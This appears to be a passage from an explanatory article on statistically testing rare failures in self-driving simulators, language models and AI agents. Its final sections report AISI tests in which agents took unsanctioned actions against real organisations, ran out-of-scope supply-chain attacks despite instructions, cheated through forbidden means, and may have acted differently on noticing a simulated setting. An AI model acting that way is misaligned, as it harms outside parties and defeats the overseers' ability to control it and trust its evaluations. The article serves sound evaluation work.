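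To limit the damage, Lipkis and Agogino suggest also running some ordinary random episodes, which give a valid upper bound on the failure rate even if none of them fails. Uesato and colleagues propose running both methods side by side and using the random estimate if the random episodes produce several failures, which at most doubles the number of episodes. Corso and colleagues describe *defensive* importance sampling, in which the tester draws a fixed share of the episodes from the natural distribution. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2. None of these measures makes a rare, unforeseen fault likely to turn up in a short test.

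In Uesato and colleagues' two tasks, the predictor doesn't seem to have missed much. They checked its estimates against 5 million random episodes for Driving and 20 million for Humanoid. This was possible only because their agents still failed often enough for random episodes to catch the failures. The same check would take far more simulation for a car with one fatal crash in 100 million miles.

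### Changing the traffic during the episode

Uesato and colleagues choose only how an episode starts. A crash on a real road may depend more on what other people do along the way, so Liu and colleagues change the behaviour of other vehicles during the drive. At each step, their simulator looks for the vehicle most likely to cause a crash and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more frequent. All other vehicles behave normally. The weight of the episode is then a product over its steps:

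weight = Π (natural probability of the manoeuvre / probability used in the test)

Such products vary widely when episodes are long. Suppose another driver has a 1% chance of cutting in at each step, and the tester raises this to 2%. Each cut-in halves the weight, and each step without one raises it by about 1%. By a common rule of thumb, 10,000 episodes of 100 steps then carry as much information as about 6,000 unweighted ones. With 1,000 steps, they are equivalent to only about 62. Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by intervening only at critical moments and with one vehicle at a time, which makes every other factor in the product 1.

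To decide which manoeuvres are dangerous, Liu and colleagues use a model of human drivers in place of the car under test. They need no access to the car's software or training records, but the model has the same weakness as a predictor trained on weaker agents, because a self-driving car may fail where a person would not. They cite a study in which more than 90% of self-driving crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. At moments that the human model rates as harmless, the simulated traffic stays natural, so the method still counts crashes correctly but finds them no faster than an ordinary simulation would. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, a simulator that instead creates difficult traffic by using records of real crashes to guide the road users around the car.

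Liu and colleagues, citing earlier research, say their method speeds up testing by "orders of magnitude" compared with natural simulated traffic. Autoware is an easy case because it crashes three times per 1,000 miles, so an ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. A car that matched the human rate in the study, three crashes per million miles, would need 33 million miles to produce as many, and a large speed-up would matter much more.

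### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. Before a car hits a pedestrian, it has to come within 10 metres, then within five, then within two. Suppose that only one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, including the first stage and the final contact. The collision rate is then 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. The tester proceeds as follows:

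1. Run 1,000 episodes from random starts. Whenever a car first comes within 10 metres of a pedestrian, save the complete state of the simulator. About 100 episodes get that far.
2. Start 1,000 new runs, each from one of the saved states chosen at random, with new random numbers for everything that follows. Save the state when the gap first falls below five metres. Again, about 100 runs do so.
3. Repeat this from the five-metre states, saving those that come within two metres.
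4. Repeat it from the two-metre states and count the collisions.
5. Multiply the four shares to get the collision rate.

These 4,000 runs give a standard error of about 19% of the rate, if a run has the same chance of reaching the next stage from every saved state. It would take about 275,000 random episodes to get the same precision. The saving is usually smaller in practice, because many of the later runs descend from the same few early ones, so they are not independent.

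One advantage of splitting over importance sampling is that it doesn't change the probability of any disturbance, so there are no weights to multiply at each step. But the simulator must be able to save and restore its state, and there must be enough randomness after the restored state for the copies to turn out differently.

Splitting also requires a graded measure of how close the system is to a violation. Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether a violation happened, so they decided against such methods. Corso and colleagues use an idea similar to splitting within importance sampling. They first learn which disturbances bring a system close to failure, then raise the threshold in stages until only real failures count.

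A poor measure can hide a failure, as a poor predictor can. A car creeping past a pedestrian on the pavement can come within two metres without any danger, while a car travelling at 60 km/h may be unable to stop when the pedestrian is 15 metres away. If the tester uses distance alone, most of the saved states may be slow, harmless passes, and the test may contain few or no runs in which a fast car fails to brake. Estimated time to contact would be a better measure.

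### Episodes that reach the time limit

All these methods estimate the rate of violations by the horizon T, and an episode that reaches T without a violation adds nothing to the total. This is reasonable in Humanoid, where episodes last at most 1,000 steps and the whole task is to stay standing until the end. But a car that stopped on the track in Driving, where the limit is 3,600 steps, would also count as free of violations.

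During the search in adaptive stress testing, Lipkis and Agogino penalize a time-out, an episode that reaches T without a failure, less the closer it came to failing, so a near miss scores better than an uneventful run. When they estimate the failure rate afterwards, they count both as zero.

Time-outs need the same weights as violations. Suppose the hard starts in the worked example time out 40% of the time and the easy ones 1%. If half the test episodes have hard starts, 20.5% of all test episodes will time out, but the weighted share, which applies to normal use, is 1.4%. Using the bounds from the refuelling examples, the eventual violation rate lies between 0.10% and 1.5%. Importance sampling reduces the number of episodes needed to estimate the lower bound, but it does not narrow the gap between the bounds.

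A predictor trained only on violations can also steer the test away from time-outs. If a robot usually freezes from a certain start, the predicted probability of a violation by step T is low, so the tester will rarely draw that start. The few such episodes in the sample have large weights, which makes the estimated time-out share unreliable. If the eventual violation rate matters, the tester can train the predictor on both violations and time-outs.

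With multilevel splitting, each copy has to continue the step count of the run it came from. If a car first comes within 10 metres at step 80 of 100, its copies have 20 steps left. Suppose a violation takes two events in succession, each with a probability of 0.1% per step. The probability that both happen within 100 steps is 0.46%. If the tester gives every copy a fresh 100 steps, the estimate is 0.91%, because some runs then last up to 200 steps. With four rare events in a row, the same mistake can make the estimate more than 20 times too high.

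Liu and colleagues count crashes per mile, so a car that stands still adds no miles to its record. In their tests, Autoware sometimes stopped unexpectedly at roundabouts, a fault its developers then fixed. A car passes the competency test if it avoids a collision, even if it waits far too long, so Liu and colleagues grade caution separately. Before unprotected left turns, Autoware was "ultra-conservative" in 66% of cases, and it still collided in 2.6%.

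## Language models: runs that reach their limit before anything unsafe happens

Language models can also fail too rarely for a short test to catch. A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so it can give thousands of safe answers to a question and then an unsafe answer to the same question. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, measure this risk by counting the responses a tester draws up to and including the first unsafe one:

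T = the smallest j for which response j is unsafe

They call T the *time-to-unsafe-sampling*. Each prompt starts an episode, and each response to it is one step. A separate program, the audit function, labels each response safe or unsafe. An episode that reaches its limit without an unsafe response is a time-out.

### Ten draws and a rate of one in a million

If each response to a prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsafe, a tester who draws ten responses has a 0.001% chance of seeing an unsafe one. Ten safe responses show only that the rate is below 26%, with 95% confidence by the zero-violation formula. That bound is about 259,000 times the true rate. Lowering it to one in a million would take about three million safe responses to this prompt alone.

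The risk can still matter once the model is in use. If a million people send the prompt, there is a 63% chance that at least one receives an unsafe response.

Drawing ten responses to each of many prompts helps estimate the average rate of unsafe responses, but it doesn't show which prompts are dangerous. A tester could train a network to predict each prompt's rate from its text. But Davidov and colleagues warn that the network may learn to ignore the risk if nearly all the examples contain no unsafe response.

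### The sampling budget as a time limit

The *sampling budget*, C, is the largest number of responses the tester will draw for a prompt. If all C responses are safe, the tester knows only that T is greater than C, so the observation is censored. The tester could always draw another response, so there is no competing outcome, and treating every unfinished series as censored is correct.

Davidov and colleagues calculate a *lower predictive bound* for each new prompt. With a 90% target, the first unsafe response should come no earlier than the bound for at least 90% of new prompts. If the unsafe rate p were known and responses were independent, the best bound would be

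ln(0.9)/ln(1 − p), rounded up

This gives 106 responses for a rate of 0.1% and 105,361 for a rate of one in a million. In practice p is unknown, so a trained network estimates it from the prompt. The network can be wrong, so the tester has to check its predictions on prompts that were not in its training data, a step called *calibration*.

### How the weights work

To check a prediction that the first unsafe response will come no earlier than the 1,000th, the tester may need to draw about 1,000 responses. Doing this for every prompt usually takes too much computation. Davidov and colleagues therefore choose prompts at random, drawing enough responses to check each chosen prompt and none for the rest. If a prompt has probability π of being chosen, they weight its result by 1/π, because it also represents similar prompts that were skipped.

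Suppose there are 1,000 calibration prompts. The predicted bound is 10 responses for 800 of them and 1,000 for the other 200. Checking them all could take 208,000 responses, but the tester can generate only 48,000. The tester checks all 800 prompts with the lower bound and a random 40 of the other 200, so each of those 40 has a weight of 5.

| Predicted bound | Prompts checked | Unsafe response before the bound | Weight | Weighted failures |
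|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 responses | 800 | 60 | 1 | 60 |
| 1,000 responses | 40 | 8 | 5 | 40 |

The estimated failure rate is (60 + 40)/1,000, or 10%, so these bounds just meet the 90% target. Without weights, the estimate would be 68/840, or 8.1%, because the long prompts would count for too little. If the estimate were above 10%, the tester would lower the bounds and check the same data again.

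Giving every prompt a budget of 48 responses would use the same total budget but could not confirm any bound of 1,000. Davidov and colleagues instead choose the selection probabilities that minimize the average weight. Each probability is capped at 1 and is otherwise inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses the check may need.

Their guarantee allows for the limited number of calibration prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new prompts that meet their bounds is at least

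90% − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ)/n)

where n is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. With about 19,900 prompts, a largest weight of 2 and δ = 5%, the guaranteed share is 85.6%. With weights of up to 10, it falls to 72.4%.

The tester also caps the bounds to keep the weights small. The cap is the largest weight, γ, times the average budget per prompt, so a largest weight of 2 and an average of ten responses give a cap of 20. A prompt with a one-in-a-million rate would then get a bound of at most 20 responses instead of 105,361. This bound is valid but gives almost no information about such a rare risk.

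### Why the budget must not follow the responses

The tester may choose the budget after reading the prompt but not after reading the responses. Otherwise the prompts the tester checks are no longer a random sample, and the weights no longer correct for the ones left out.

In the example above, suppose half of the 200 long prompts never produce an unsafe response, and the other half produce one before the bound 40% of the time. A random 40 of these prompts would produce eight failures on average. Suppose instead that the tester reads a few responses to every long prompt and continues only with the 40 that look safest. If all 40 come from the harmless half, the estimated failure rate drops from 10% to 6%. If the tester continues with the 40 that look most suspicious and all of them come from the dangerous half, the estimate rises to 14%.

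Stopping at the first unsafe response is allowed, because T is then known and further responses would add nothing.

The guarantee holds even if the responses to a prompt depend on one another, as when an attacker rewrites a question after each refusal. But the prompts must be independent and come from the same distribution as those in later use. The 90% is an average over all prompts. The bounds could hold 100% of the time for four-fifths of the prompts and 50% of the time for the rest, so a user cannot pick out the prompts with the highest bounds and assume that 90% of those bounds will hold.

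### The test with Llama 3.2

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 99,442 sentences for measuring toxic language. The first half of each sentence served as the prompt, and Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta, completed it. A program called Detoxify scored the completions for toxicity, and those scoring above 0.5 counted as unsafe. Half of the prompts, with 500 responses each, were used to train the predictor. A tenth were used for validation, a fifth for calibration and a fifth for the final test. The experiment used about 30 million responses in total.

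They compared three methods over five runs. The uncalibrated method used the predictor's bounds unchanged. The naive method calibrated the bounds but set each budget at random, regardless of the prompt. As a result, few prompts with high predicted bounds got enough responses to check those bounds, and those that did had large weights. The optimized method used the selection rule described above.

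| Method | Share of prompts that met the bound (target 90%) | Size of the bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | above target | lower than necessary |
| Naive | below target and unstable with small budgets | varied widely with small budgets |
| Optimized | close to 90% at every budget | rose with the budget, past the uncalibrated bounds |

In a second experiment, with 100,000 artificial prompts of known risk, the uncalibrated bounds were too high instead of too low, so a tester can't assume that an unchecked predictor errs on the safe side.

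Time-outs also affected the final check. Davidov and colleagues drew at most 2,400 responses per test prompt, but some uncalibrated and naive bounds were higher than that. If a prompt had one of these higher bounds and all 2,400 responses were safe, they couldn't tell whether the bound was correct. They counted these prompts first as failures and then as successes, and reported both results as limits, much like the bounds for policy A's time-outs.

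They also treated Detoxify's labels as correct, because people could not label millions of responses. Labeling errors matter more as the true rate falls. If the true failure rate were one in a million and an audit program wrongly flagged one safe response in 10,000, it would produce about 100 false alarms for every real failure.

### Agents with token and time limits

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, usually with software tools. The horizon may be a number of turns, hours or *tokens* (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). An agent's run can also end when the agent reaches a goal, unlike a series of responses to one prompt.

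Long runs make it expensive to show that violations are rare. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has an especially difficult simulated company network called Zero Energy. In December 2026, the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on this network took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, the 299 clean runs needed to support a violation rate below 1% would cost about $50,000, and the 2,995 needed for a rate below 0.1% would cost about $500,000.

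Tests with large budgets therefore tend to have few runs. In an earlier capability test, AISI averaged 15 runs for each of three models up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. If a tester looked for violations in such data and found none, the upper bound on the violation rate would be 18% at 10 million tokens and 45% at 100 million. The tester could combine the short and long runs using the cumulative incidence, but only if the choice of which runs to continue did not depend on how the agents were behaving.

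Adjusting the number of runs raises a similar problem. AISI's optstop tool ends a test once its estimates are precise or stable enough. Stability is a poor guide for rare violations, because after 20 runs without a violation the estimated rate has stayed at zero but the upper bound is still 14%. A tester who stops early needs a confidence sequence instead.

### Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs

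In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity task 122 times with seven models, after switching off the models' protective filters and giving the agents internet access. OpenAI explains that the agents were allowed to attack a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data, but not to interact with systems outside it. AISI had not told them explicitly how they could use the internet.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 of the runs, in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two in a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and found no resulting real-world harm. The remaining counts come from subtraction, and the intervals are Clopper–Pearson.

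| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0% to 36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 14.9% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.0% to 14.6% |

The runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and other material online, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. The intervals are therefore too narrow. If the runs had been independent and the two named models equally likely to act this way, a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. Because the runs were not independent, this calculation overstates the evidence for a difference between the models.

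The task's settings also affected the rate. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope. AISI thinks agents are more likely to go beyond their scope when a task is nearly impossible, although some did so even with the right instructions. An agent that cannot reach its goal also works for longer, which gives it more time to commit a violation.

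The total of 122 includes any runs that reached a limit. These count as free of unsanctioned actions unless the agent had already taken one. AISI's summary doesn't include the number of runs that reached a limit. If 20 did so without a violation, for example, the share of all runs that would eventually have contained one could be from 8.2% to 24.6%.

AISI also cut some runs short. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and AISI stopped every run within an hour. Runs still in progress had less time to produce a violation, which lowers the measured rate. But AISI stopped the test because of a violation, which tends to raise the estimated rate. Without knowing when and how each run ended, a reader can't tell which effect was larger.

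### An unrequested attack in 29.2% of runs

In September 2026, AISI reported on a simulated test in which the agents could not reach real systems and the protective filters were again off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after AISI stated the scope more clearly in the instructions.

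Help Net Security gives no run counts. If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, the smallest number that produces both percentages is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and three by Sol. The 95% intervals would then be 17.0% to 44.1% for Astra and 1.3% to 17.2% for Sol. Two equally risky models would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. If GPT-5.5 had 48 clean runs, its rate could still be as high as 7.4%. These intervals illustrate the likely uncertainty, but the count of 48 is inferred from the percentages.

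The article also doesn't mention how many runs reached a limit, or how AISI classified them. This could affect the comparison, because the percentages cover only completed attacks. Suppose two models each start an attack in 30% of runs, but the slower one finishes only a fifth of its attacks before the limit. Its measured rate would be 6%. Sol may well be slower or less skilled than Astra, since it never solved Zero Energy and Astra did so in every completed run. A tester could separate speed from willingness by also recording when each model first attempted something outside its scope.

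AISI says the test's main limitation is instead that Astra may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its surroundings were simulated.

OpenAI's own test ranked the models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the intended scope. Its *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, without the safeguards used in the released product, Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less favourable independent findings, although the accompanying system card described them.

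The results don't necessarily contradict each other. The two tests used different tasks and different definitions of a violation, so they measured different rates. A developer can't rely on either figure for a third setting without testing Astra there too.

### When one class of runs decides the result

The December results for Zero Energy show how much an unfinished run can change an estimate. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short, and AISI left that run out of the success count. With 11 successes in 11 runs, the lower 95% limit on the success rate is 71.5%. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would reduce the limit to 61.5%.

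Leaving the run out is reasonable because the fault had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour. But a fault is more likely to interrupt a long run than a short one, so leaving such runs out can slightly favour quick successes. A 24-hour time limit would have changed the result far more. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so it would have solved the network in fewer than half of its runs, while GPT-6.2 Astra would have solved it in at least half.

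The way a tester counts runs in which an agent cheats can also decide the result. Suppose an agent attempts a task 20 times. It succeeds honestly eight times, fails honestly six times and cheats six times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the tester discards those runs and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the pass mark is 50%, the agent fails under the first rule and passes under the other two.

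This success rate measures capability, not safety. A run with cheating also differs from a time-out, which a longer run might settle, because the tester already knows what happened and has to decide how to score it.

That decision is simpler for a safety test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) explains that AISI counts an agent as cheating if it pursues its goal by forbidden or out-of-scope means. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If the safety rule forbids such actions, these runs contain the violations the test is meant to count, and discarding them would reduce the measured violation rate to zero.
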